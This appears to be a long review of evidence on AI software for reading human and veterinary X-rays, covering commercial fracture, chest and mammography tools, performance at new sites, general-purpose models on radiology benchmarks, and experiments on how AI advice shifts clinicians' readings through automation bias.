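Part of the gap in scores between a chest test and a whole-abdomen test comes from how they were marked. Vetology's program wrote a report covering a range of diseases for every dog in the New York test, but Kim and colleagues marked only one item in each. Inventing a tumour or missing a broken rib would not have changed the score. The Murdoch team marked many findings in each dog. A clinic has to deal with every error in a report, so a score for one condition will usually overstate the report's overall reliability.

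The more findings software checks for, the more likely it is to report a false one. Suppose that it checks an X-ray for 20 findings with a specificity of 95% for each, slightly better than SignalPET's 94.4%. If its errors are independent, it will get all 20 right in only 36% of healthy animals (0.95^20) and report at least one false finding in the other 64%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same poor images, so fewer animals would be affected, but some of those would have several false findings each.

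Developers also need examples of each condition. Ndiaye and colleagues report that SignalPET typically trained each of its models on 10,000 to 60,000 images. Many abdominal conditions are too uncommon to provide that many images, though an enlarged heart is common enough. *Deep learning for diagnostic and clinical decision support in companion animals*, a systematic review, found that programs that choose between two answers had the highest reported accuracy, up to 99%, while results varied for programs that choose among many. The review also found that few researchers had tested their programs on outside data, so accuracy may be lower than 99% at another clinic.

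Abnormalities are easier to see in the chest because air-filled lungs look dark on an X-ray, so fluid or an enlarged heart stands out against them. In the abdomen, the bowel, liver and spleen are similar shades of grey, and their edges are visible mostly because of a little fat between them. Fluid or inflammation can blur those edges, which radiologists call reduced serosal detail. This was among the most common findings in the Murdoch dogs, and it makes everything else in the abdomen harder to see.

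Some questions can be answered from the image alone. Radiologists judge the size of a dog's heart by measuring it against the vertebrae on the same X-ray, so software that measures correctly will agree with them. Rubini and colleagues describe a network that scored 0.97 at recognising enlarged hearts by this standard, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2026, Texas A&M reported that RadAnalyzer, an application for phones and web browsers, measures heart size about as accurately as trained clinicians do. A bowel obstruction, however, may show only indirectly on an X-ray. In some obstructed dogs, no reader could make the diagnosis from the X-ray, so even very good software will score lower when its answers are checked against surgical findings.

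Software can score poorly even when it is tested on a single condition. Vetology's program missed nearly half of the dogs with lung nodules, and Rubini and colleagues report that a network for cat chest X-rays did well on most findings but poorly on lung masses. A nodule can be small, and a rib or the heart can obscure it, whereas heart failure usually changes a large part of the image. Vetology's own published figures for the abdomen show the same pattern, with a sensitivity of 99.2% for pregnancy with visible fetal skeletons and 65.2% for a change in the size of the left kidney.

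## Tests of software for human imaging on stored images

Fracture software for people has some of the advantages that helped the heart-failure program for dogs. It has one main task, bone stands out on an X-ray, and hospitals image enough injured people to give developers plenty of examples. Researchers have also run several commercial fracture tools on the same patients' images, which shows how much the choice of product matters.

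### Three fracture tools in one hospital

Luiken, Lemke and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures*, compared BoneView (Gleamer), Rayvolve (AZmed) and RBfracture (Radiobotics). They used 2,926 X-rays of 1,037 adults at the Technical University of Munich, covering 22 parts of the body. The team collected the images prospectively between January and March 2025, so the mix of patients was closer to ordinary work than in a set of chosen archive cases. As in a test on stored images, the team measured only how well the software's answers matched a reference standard. That standard was the radiologist's report, or the CT result for patients who had a CT scan.

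Just under 30% of the patients had a fracture. The last two columns of the table apply each tool's sensitivity and specificity to 100 such patients.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients with a missed fracture | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayvolve | 79.5% | 90.3% | 6 | 7 |
| BoneView | 75.6% | 92.3% | 7 | 5 |
| RBfracture | 60.9% | 93.6% | 12 | 5 |

Morton, in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*, reports that the team suggested Rayvolve for initial screening, BoneView for confirming negative findings and RBfracture for ruling fractures out. The suggestion for RBfracture fits poorly with the figures. A tool for ruling out fractures has to miss very few, and about 15% of RBfracture's "no fracture" reads would be wrong in this group, compared with 9% of Rayvolve's. High specificity makes a positive read more believable, but RBfracture had little advantage there.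 About 80% of its positive reads would be right, compared with 77% for Rayvolve and 81% for BoneView.

Some of the missed fractures probably mattered little because they were old. Only 13.7% of the patients had an acute fracture, so more than half of those with a fracture had only older ones. The three tools performed about equally well on acute fractures, which suggests that RBfracture did worse than the other two mainly because of old fractures. None of the tools was more than 91% accurate for acute fractures, compared with 86% for a program that never reported one.

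For harder tasks, the team reported the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect reader scores 100%. For a reader who answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the Munich figures for all fractures match that average. The radiologists' scores in the next table come from *Real-world clinical impact of three commercial AI algorithms on musculoskeletal radiography interpretation* (Prucker, Lemke and colleagues, 2026), in which two radiologists with four and five years' experience read what appear to be the same examinations, at first without AI.

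| AUC | Fracture tools | Radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any fracture | 77.2% to 84.9% | 95.4% and 96.5% |
| Acute fracture | 84.8% to 87.8% | not given |
| Multiple fractures | 64.2% to 73.4% | not given |
| Fluid in a joint | 58.0% to 73.6% | 92.5% and 96.8% |
| Dislocation | 54.5% (BoneView), 61.9% (Rayvolve) | 90.7% and 92.7% |

The comparison may make the radiologists look better than they are, because for patients without a CT scan the correct answer most likely came only from other radiologists' opinions. That could hardly explain the gap in dislocations. If the team calculated those AUCs in the same way, BoneView's sensitivity and specificity for dislocation add up to only 109%. If neither product raised any false alarms, BoneView found about 9% of the dislocations and Rayvolve about 24%. Doctors can often recognise a dislocated joint before they take an X-ray, so this weakness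 may do less harm than you would expect from these figures.

Multiple fractures are a greater worry. If the software marks only one, its overall answer, "fracture", is still right, but the doctor may assume the rest of the image is normal and treat only that fracture.

### Easier and harder fractures

RBfracture did much better elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a test on 1,500 consecutive patients with suspected limb fractures, 500 each from hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Sensitivity was 80% to 86% and specificity 93% to 96%. Differences between the patients probably explain much of the gap from Munich's 61%, since everyone in this test had come with a suspected fracture, while many in Munich had old fractures.

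Fracture software had its best result on breaks near the top of the thigh bone in which the pieces have not shifted, so the X-ray can look almost normal. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* compared an AI system with radiologists on 197 patients with this fracture and 197 without. The software identified 189 of the fractures, called six doubtful and missed two. The radiologists identified 160, called 22 doubtful and missed 15. The published sensitivities, 99.0% for the software and 91.4% for the radiologists, leave out the doubtful cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers the sensitivities to 95.9% and 81.2% and widens the software's lead. The software raised only one false alarm among the 197 patients without a fracture, though it called another eight doubtful.

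General fracture tools have more trouble with subtle injuries. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025) compared BoneView and RBfracture. Subtle abnormalities made up 66% of one tool's misses and 70% of the other's, but at most 20% of either tool's correct detections. The two tools' answers agreed almost perfectly, so a clinic would gain little by buying both. Doctors also tend to miss subtle fractures, so the tools may often fail on the same images as their users. The hip test is encouraging because the software found fractures that radiologists had missed.

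### Five hundred chest X-rays

Software that reads chest X-rays checks for many abnormalities at once, so false alarms add up. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that checks for ten findings, on 500 chest X-rays from an outpatient clinic in Rome. Two radiologists with less than a year's experience read the same images without the software. A senior radiologist determined the correct answers.

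| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 100 patients without findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit's software | 96.9% | 63.9% | 36 |
| First young radiologist | 80.6% | 93.2% | 7 |
| Second young radiologist | 82.9% | 95.5% | 4 or 5 |

Giuliani and colleagues do not say whether the 63.9% is a share of patients or of individual findings, but their other figures suggest patients. The software's specificity for single findings averaged about 95%, ranging from 82.8% for nodules to 99.9% for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest). Multiplying the nine published values, as in the earlier example of a veterinary report with 20 findings, gives 63% as the share of healthy patients with no false alarms.

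The software raised more false alarms for nodules than for any other finding. It flagged a nodule in about 17 of every 100 patients who didn't have one, and such a flag can lead to a CT scan and worry the patient.

If 20 of every 100 patients have something wrong, the software finds 19 of them and raises 29 false alarms. The young radiologists find 16 or 17 and raise about four or five. The software therefore finds roughly three more patients but raises about 24 more false alarms, or eight for each extra patient. That might be worthwhile for collapsed lungs but not for old scars. Lunit's program gives the likelihood of each finding as a percentage, so a different cut-off would change both numbers.

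The team's method of setting the correct answers could have raised or lowered the software's score. The senior radiologist used the same software while deciding them, which probably drew some of the answers towards it. But nobody checked the images against CT, and Giuliani and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced radiologist may be too sceptical of AI, so some "false" alarms may have been real. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the senior radiologist recorded 56 enlarged hearts but the published sensitivities for that finding fit a total of 38. The decimals should not be relied on, although no plausible correction would close a gap of about 30 points in specificity.

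Other tests have found the same general pattern. Giuliani and colleagues cite a study by Plesner and colleagues of four commercial chest tools and 2,040 patients, which found high sensitivity, very reliable negative reads and much less reliable positive ones.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that software did worse in external validation than on its developers' own data in all six studies it examined. Some of the drops were small, such as one program's fall in accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%. The largest came when Harper and colleagues tried their network on older trauma patients. Sensitivity stayed at about 85%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means that false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 unaffected patients. The review suggests that the older patients' anatomy or the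 quality of their scans may have been responsible. Older people have more worn joints and healed injuries, any of which might resemble a new injury.

A research program described in *NeuroPlast* became less accurate on X-rays from other countries, which is a common problem. Its developers trained it to recognise pneumonia on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, then tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The program still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia, but it labelled 41% of the normal chests as diseased. Its AUC remained high, at 0.949, so it usually gave sick patients higher scores than healthy ones, but many healthy patients now scored above the cut-off that suited Guangzhou. A developer could correct much of this by choosing a new cut-off on local images, without retraining the network. The country, the patients and probably the equipment all changed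 at once, so we can't tell from this test which of them caused the fall.

Equipment can affect how well software performs because the numbers in an image file depend on the machine as well as the patient. *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection*, a review, lists the scanner model, slice thickness and method of reconstructing the image among the causes of variation in CT. Developers can remove some of that variation before the software reads the scan. *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* describes a program that outlines diseased areas of lung. Its developers first converted every scan to a common resolution and brightness scale, then measured how closely the program's outlines overlapped the correct ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The program scored 0.83 on scans from GE and Siemens machines and 0.85 on scans from Philips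 machines. The difference was not significant, though the groups were small.

Positive reads are also less reliable where disease is rarer, as in the example of the vomiting dogs. In Munich, where three patients in ten had a fracture, 77% of Rayvolve's positive reads were right. If only one in ten had a fracture, 48% would be right. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* reports positive predictive values of 94.5% to 99.2% for three tools on children's forearms and lower legs. These values are so high partly because about half of the X-rays showed an injury, judging from the published figures. A family doctor who X-rays every sore wrist could not expect values as high. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broader review, adds that referral patterns differ between regions. A specialist hospital may see more advanced disease,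 which is usually easier to detect.

Software can also become less accurate after a hospital has tested it, without anyone noticing. This problem, known as performance drift, can occur when staff replace an X-ray detector or adjust the exposure settings, the local population ages, or the vendor updates the program. In RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, the radiologists Isabel Molwitz and Eliot Siegel warn buyers about drift but do not say how large it tends to be.

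Siegel also says that commercial models have under-diagnosed marginalised groups, but again gives no figures. An average can hide such a problem. If software finds 85% of fractures in most patients but only 60% in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, its overall sensitivity is still 82.5%. Training labels can cause the problem. If doctors missed more disease in one group, software trained on their reports can learn to classify such images as normal.

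In the children's fracture test, the three tools had sensitivities of 88.4% to 94.7% on forearms and lower legs, but 72.8% to 91.6% on elbows. A child's elbow contains several growth centres that turn to bone at different ages, which can make a normal elbow look broken or hide a fracture. In the three-hospital test of RBfracture in adults, sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the other two. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection*, the researchers concluded that the tool might need local validation and adjustments for particular body parts.

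### General-purpose models

A clinic might now ask a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, to read an image instead of buying software made for the purpose. These models have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on difficult cases, and trainee radiologists beat every model in every body system. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the same 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed 51% correctly, and averaged 57% over three runs with more computation. OpenAI's GPT-5 had earlier scored 30%. Trainees scored 45% and qualified radiologists 83%.

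The same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, then built a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models on it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models nearly matched radiologists on plain accuracy but did worse on the main score, which takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns full marks, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

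With the penalty, a reader who gets 140 of the 200 cases right and is fully confident about all 200 scores 800, while one who gets the same 140 right and declines the other 60 scores 1,400. The second reader is much more useful to a clinic, because the doctor can send the declined cases to a specialist. According to The Decoder, models trained specifically for medicine were among the worst in this respect. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

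These tests used hard cases in which the task was to name the diagnosis, so the scores do not measure sensitivity or false-alarm rates on ordinary chest and wrist images. None of the tests compared a general model with a commercial fracture or chest tool on the same images. The nearest comparison is *RadMatch* (2026), which scored chest X-ray reports from ten models finding by finding. The models built for chest X-rays did best. Google's MedGemma 27B, a broader medical model, came last on two of the three image collections, partly because its reports contained hedged statements and unsupported findings.

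Even the best models reported only 48% to 60% of the significant findings on chest X-rays and at most 38% on CT. For comparison, the researchers included a fixed report that described everything as normal, and only three of the ten models beat it on the largest chest collection. Older scoring methods, which compare wording, often ranked the fixed report at or near the top for CT. A vendor's claim that its draft reports closely resemble radiologists' reports may therefore be very weak evidence of their accuracy.

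Finding abnormalities seems to be harder for general models than operating the image viewer. *ABRA* (2026) gave ten models control of a viewer and asked them to mark lesions. When given the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98. When they had to find the lesions themselves, they scored 0.02 and 0.03, and the best of the ten models scored only 0.25.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, describe a related failure in seven leading systems. They tested the systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead readers who rely on familiar patterns, and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Because the team chose cases to provoke errors, the test cannot show how often this happens in practice. The results still suggest that a general model would not solve the trouble fracture tools have with multiple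 injuries.

Radiologists often tell liver tumours apart by comparing CT scans taken at different moments after an injection of dye, but some models made for CT accept only one of these scans at a time. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) tested two of these, the general-purpose models RADAR and Merlin. The researchers had to process the scans separately, much as most veterinary programs read each view of a dog on its own.

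A model can score well without reading the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a set of 80 chest X-rays with a question about whether a particular finding was present, and the right answer was always yes. Three radiologists scored 81%, 59% and 74%, while a control program that received only the text scored 84%. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, scored 100%, but answering yes every time would give the same score. A clinic's own test would have the same flaw if it tried a chatbot on a few interesting cases that were all abnormal.

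### From a stored image to a patient

Even a well-designed test on stored images cannot show whether the software's reading would have changed a patient's care, because no doctor is waiting to act on it. A doctor might dismiss each of the 36 false alarms per 100 normal chests in a few seconds, or might order a CT scan for each. In the hip test, the software left 14 of the 394 examinations in doubt and the radiologists left 28. Fewer doubtful answers could mean fewer CT scans, but only if doctors trusted the software enough not to order them. A patient who cannot stand after a fall may get a scan whatever anyone sees on the X-ray.

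The patient may also be no better off when the software is right and the doctor acts on its finding. Finding a tiny crack in a finger changes little if the doctor would have splinted it anyway, whereas finding a hip fracture before the pieces shift could spare the patient a bigger operation. Each counts as one correct detection in a test of accuracy.

To measure such effects, researchers have to give the software to working clinicians and compare their patients with those of clinicians who do not have it. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned trial of this kind with RBfracture, in which researchers will randomly assign whole groups rather than individual patients to the arms of the trial. The software will draw boxes around suspicious areas and display them beside the original X-ray, and clinicians can disregard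 them. The researchers will use the same version of the software throughout so that an update cannot change the results.

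## Experiments on how AI changes the clinician's own reading

In a reader experiment, the same clinicians read the same stored images with and without AI, and researchers score both sets of answers against a reference standard. Because researchers compare each clinician's two readings, they need fewer clinicians than if they compared two separate groups. The main difficulty is that clinicians may remember the images, so teams usually leave several weeks between the two readings. Careful teams also vary the order, because a reader may do better the second time through practice.

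Commercial software may make too few mistakes in an ordinary set of images for researchers to study how clinicians react to them. Some researchers therefore pick cases that the software got wrong, and others alter its answers without telling the clinicians. These experiments show how a wrong answer from the software affects a clinician's reading, but not how often a clinic should expect one.

### Why accurate software and a competent reader can make a poor pair

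A clinician who sees an AI read has to decide how far to move towards it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe that decision with a formula from behavioural economics. It works in odds, so a 30% chance of disease becomes 3 to 7, or 0.43. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

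The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the software's output is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. An ideal reader sets both weights, b and d, to 1, and counts only what the output adds to what they have already seen. A reader whose b is larger than d has automation bias, and Agarwal and colleagues call the opposite "automation neglect".

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and would treat at 50%. The software then flags the image, which it does three times as often for patients with pneumonia as for patients without it. If the radiologist counts the flag as independent evidence, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, a chance of 56%, and the patient gets treatment. But the software may have reacted to the same shadow. If the flag should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.2, the correct chance is 34%, which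 is below the treatment threshold, and the radiologist would have decided better without the software.

A radiologist who gave the flag half its weight (b = 0.5) would arrive at 43% and not treat, so underweighting the flag would partly cancel the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Double-counting can make decisions worse, but Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone can't, because the reader still moves in the right direction.

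### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

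| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion from the AI. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying the answers.

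The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not also read the mammograms without AI, so they might have rated some of the 12 wrongly anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. A wrong rating also does not always change a woman's care, because she returns to routine screening after either of the two lowest ratings for a completed mammogram.

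A team in Milan has since used real software and included an unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, then with AI plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. The team secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before deciding, they followed it 36.1% of the time. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists. On the unaltered cases, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

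The benefit of unaltered software can be small. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) reports a test of a commercial product, Transpara, with 12 radiologists and 150 screening mammograms. With it, the area under the curve rose by 4%, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that the radiologists spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas.

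### Good predictions that radiologists did not use well

Agarwal and colleagues first reported their own experiment in 2023, and its main result was almost the reverse of automation bias. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program that gives a probability for each abnormality. The reference standard was the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

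CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so combining the two could improve accuracy. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although their estimates moved 18% closer to the software's. Seeing the predictions helped when the software was confident that an abnormality was absent, and made accuracy worse when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

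A formula that combined underweighting with double counting best fitted the participants' behaviour. They had read about the software's accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output before starting, but this short introduction did not prevent either mistake. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the software alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the software's answer. They measured accuracy by how closely readings matched specialists' opinions.

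*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares these data with a new experiment on AI advice. People gave too little weight to the AI in both, and the paper's estimates suggest that they gave it more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested whether software helped radiologists find intussusception on children's abdominal X-rays. In this condition, one piece of bowel slides inside the next and can block it. The software alone found 81.7% of cases. Three radiologists found 49.7% without its help and 47.6% with it. Their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, and one radiologist who had started at 55% gained the most. The radiologists seem to have accepted the software's "normal" reads and discounted its positive ones.

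Dratsch's radiologists relied on AI too much and Agarwal's too little, but the two results are compatible. A reader who cannot tell good advice from bad, and moves halfway towards all of it, will make too little use of some correct advice and adopt some wrong advice. Over-reliance shows up in an experiment full of wrong suggestions, and under-reliance in one where most predictions are good.

### Which clinicians gain

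AI can make some radiologists much more accurate and others much less accurate even when its average effect is zero. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the same radiologists on 15 chest findings. It measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, errors averaged roughly 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. On the broad question of whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from a 5.6-point fall in error to an 8.9-point rise.

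Yu and colleagues could not identify in advance which readers AI would help, which makes it hard for a department to give AI only to those people. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who gained, and neither did how well they read images without AI. This last result contradicts the common belief that weaker readers gain most.

The belief that AI helps weaker radiologists most may come partly from regression to the mean. A radiologist who does badly on a batch of cases partly through bad luck will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to identify weak readers and to measure their improvement, they can mistake this change in luck for a benefit of the software. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between weak initial performance and improvement with AI when they used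 the same cases for both measurements, but it disappeared when they used separate cases.

The accuracy of the software's prediction mattered more than the characteristics of the radiologist. When the software was within 20 points of the correct probability, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When the software was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by nearly 17.

Everyone in that analysis was a radiologist, however, and the gap between a radiologist and a non-specialist is wider. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* included two emergency doctors and a radiologist with two years' experience. With AI, their average area under the curve rose from 0.735 to 0.818, and both sensitivity and specificity improved. Two senior radiologists scored above 0.86 without AI, so the software narrowed the gap but did not close it. With only five readers,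 the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

### A wrong "normal" and a wrong alarm

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how the same readers were affected when AI wrongly called a mammogram normal and when it wrongly flagged one. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The team deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly flagged.

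| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the healthy women whom it marked | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the software missed, a typical reader found ten when reading alone but only five or six when using the software. The software's wrong marks on 14 healthy women did not cause extra recalls. A typical reader correctly cleared three of these women when reading alone and five or six with the software. By this measure, wrongly calling an image normal was clearly the software's more dangerous error, and the team advises setting cut-offs accordingly.

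The result for false alarms should be read with caution, because the software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her before they saw the marks, and only two did afterwards. They may have been reassured by the low scores, in which case the test is weak evidence of how they would treat a false alarm with a high score. All ten also read the images first without AI and then with it, so a general reluctance to recall in the second round could explain part of both changes.

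Eye tracking showed that the readers looked around slightly less when the software had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47 without AI. That difference of about two a minute seems too small to explain why they missed so many cancers. They probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

Other evidence from breast screening suggests that experienced readers resist AI alarms. In a Stockholm programme, software served as a third reader for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, against 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, concluded that this resistance may reduce the benefit of AI in screening. But scepticism can also help readers correct AI errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched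 double-reading breast screening cohort* found that, after a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software had lower specificity at the chosen cut-off.

False AI findings can alarm less experienced readers much more than experienced ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Half of the scans had a false AI finding. The three trainees rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of the 30 readings with AI, up from 9 without it. The most experienced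 radiologists did not become more suspicious.

When the software was right, the same trainees' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. The gain is probably overstated, because the team chose scans based on what the software had marked, so there were few chances for it to miss an aneurysm and reassure a trainee.

Yu and colleagues measured both directions of error and reached the opposite conclusion from Taib and colleagues. When the software put the probability of a chest finding 20 to 60 points too low, the radiologists' error still fell by two or three points, but it rose by three to five when the software was too high by the same amount. The radiologists may already have been overestimating those findings without the software, so even an estimate that was too low helped. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring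 a psychological mechanism from the figures. Their measure also counts small changes in stated probability that might not change any decision, whereas Taib and colleagues counted cancers that readers found or missed. For a clinic worried about missed disease, Taib's mammography experiment is more relevant, even though it was much smaller.

Even when a wrong AI reading doesn't change a clinician's answer, it can falsely reassure them if they become more confident without looking at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, recorded why they revised their readings after seeing the AI's. When they changed the category, the software had sometimes pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their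 first judgement.

### Veterinarians reading with AI

The veterinary evidence is thin, and the main experiment is old. Boissady, de La Comble and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence evaluating primary thoracic lesions has an overall lower error rate*, compared software, veterinarians, and veterinarians using the software on chest X-rays. The software alone made fewer errors than the veterinarians did with or without it. Veterinarians using the software would have matched its error rate if they had accepted every read, so they must have rejected its correct reads more often than they corrected its errors.

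An overall error rate has the same weakness as plain accuracy and cannot show whether the veterinarians rejected correct alarms or correct "normal" reads. Five years later, Joslyn and colleagues were still asking whether veterinarians rely on AI too much or overrule it when they should.

Joslyn and colleagues also argue that general practitioners may lack the training to question a wrong AI read. If so, the clinicians who could benefit most from AI are also the least able to use it safely. Experiments on human images give some support to both points. Emergency doctors benefited from hip fracture software, and trainees found more aneurysms with AI. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in all three experiments that deliberately showed readers wrong AI reads and compared levels of experience.

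A practitioner can benefit from the software without recognising its wrong reads. One who copied every answer would perform as well as the software, which is an improvement wherever the software is more accurate than the practitioner. That is plausible for heart failure in dogs, but for a blocked bowel it depends heavily on the product. A veterinarian who would have found 12 of 20 obstructions alone would find about 14 by copying the best of the six services in the Murdoch test, and about five by copying the weakest.

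A veterinarian who copies the AI's reading also discards what they learned from examining the animal. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment improved when they received a clinical history, and a veterinarian who has felt a dog's abdomen may know something the X-ray does not show. The argument about general practitioners is strongest against software of unknown accuracy, because a practitioner who cannot judge individual reads has to judge the product instead.

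### Reading first, heatmaps and probabilities

The simplest proposed remedy is to read the image before opening the AI output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available, but the Milan experiment, which Pesapane also led, gives it little support. When radiologists saw the altered recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings. When they read the image first, they still abandoned a correct answer for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180.

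The two counts are not quite equivalent, because some of the 65 errors might have happened without AI, while all 61 were correct answers that the radiologist gave up. Reading first may therefore protect even less than it appears to from these figures. It does leave a record of the first answer, so a clinic can later check when the radiologist switched to the software's answer and whether the switch was correct.

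Reading the image before seeing the AI output also conflicts with what many radiologists want. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists, most of whom strongly preferred the AI output to be available instantly or already visible while they read. However, half mentioned that they would like to use AI as a second reader.

Heatmaps appeared to work much better in Milan. When radiologists saw the recommendation before reading the image, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. When they read the image first, the rates were 33.9% and 17.2%. But the heatmap session came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same images for the third time. The team had also altered the recommendation and presumably not the map, and the mismatch may have given readers a clue that a real software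 error would not. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something, not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Another suggestion is to show how confident the software is. RSNA reports that Dratsch recommended displaying the probability of each output. Agarwal's participants saw these probabilities and did not improve on average, because middling probabilities made them perform worse. Hiding uncertain predictions might work better, but that idea comes from a calculation, not from a test of such a display.

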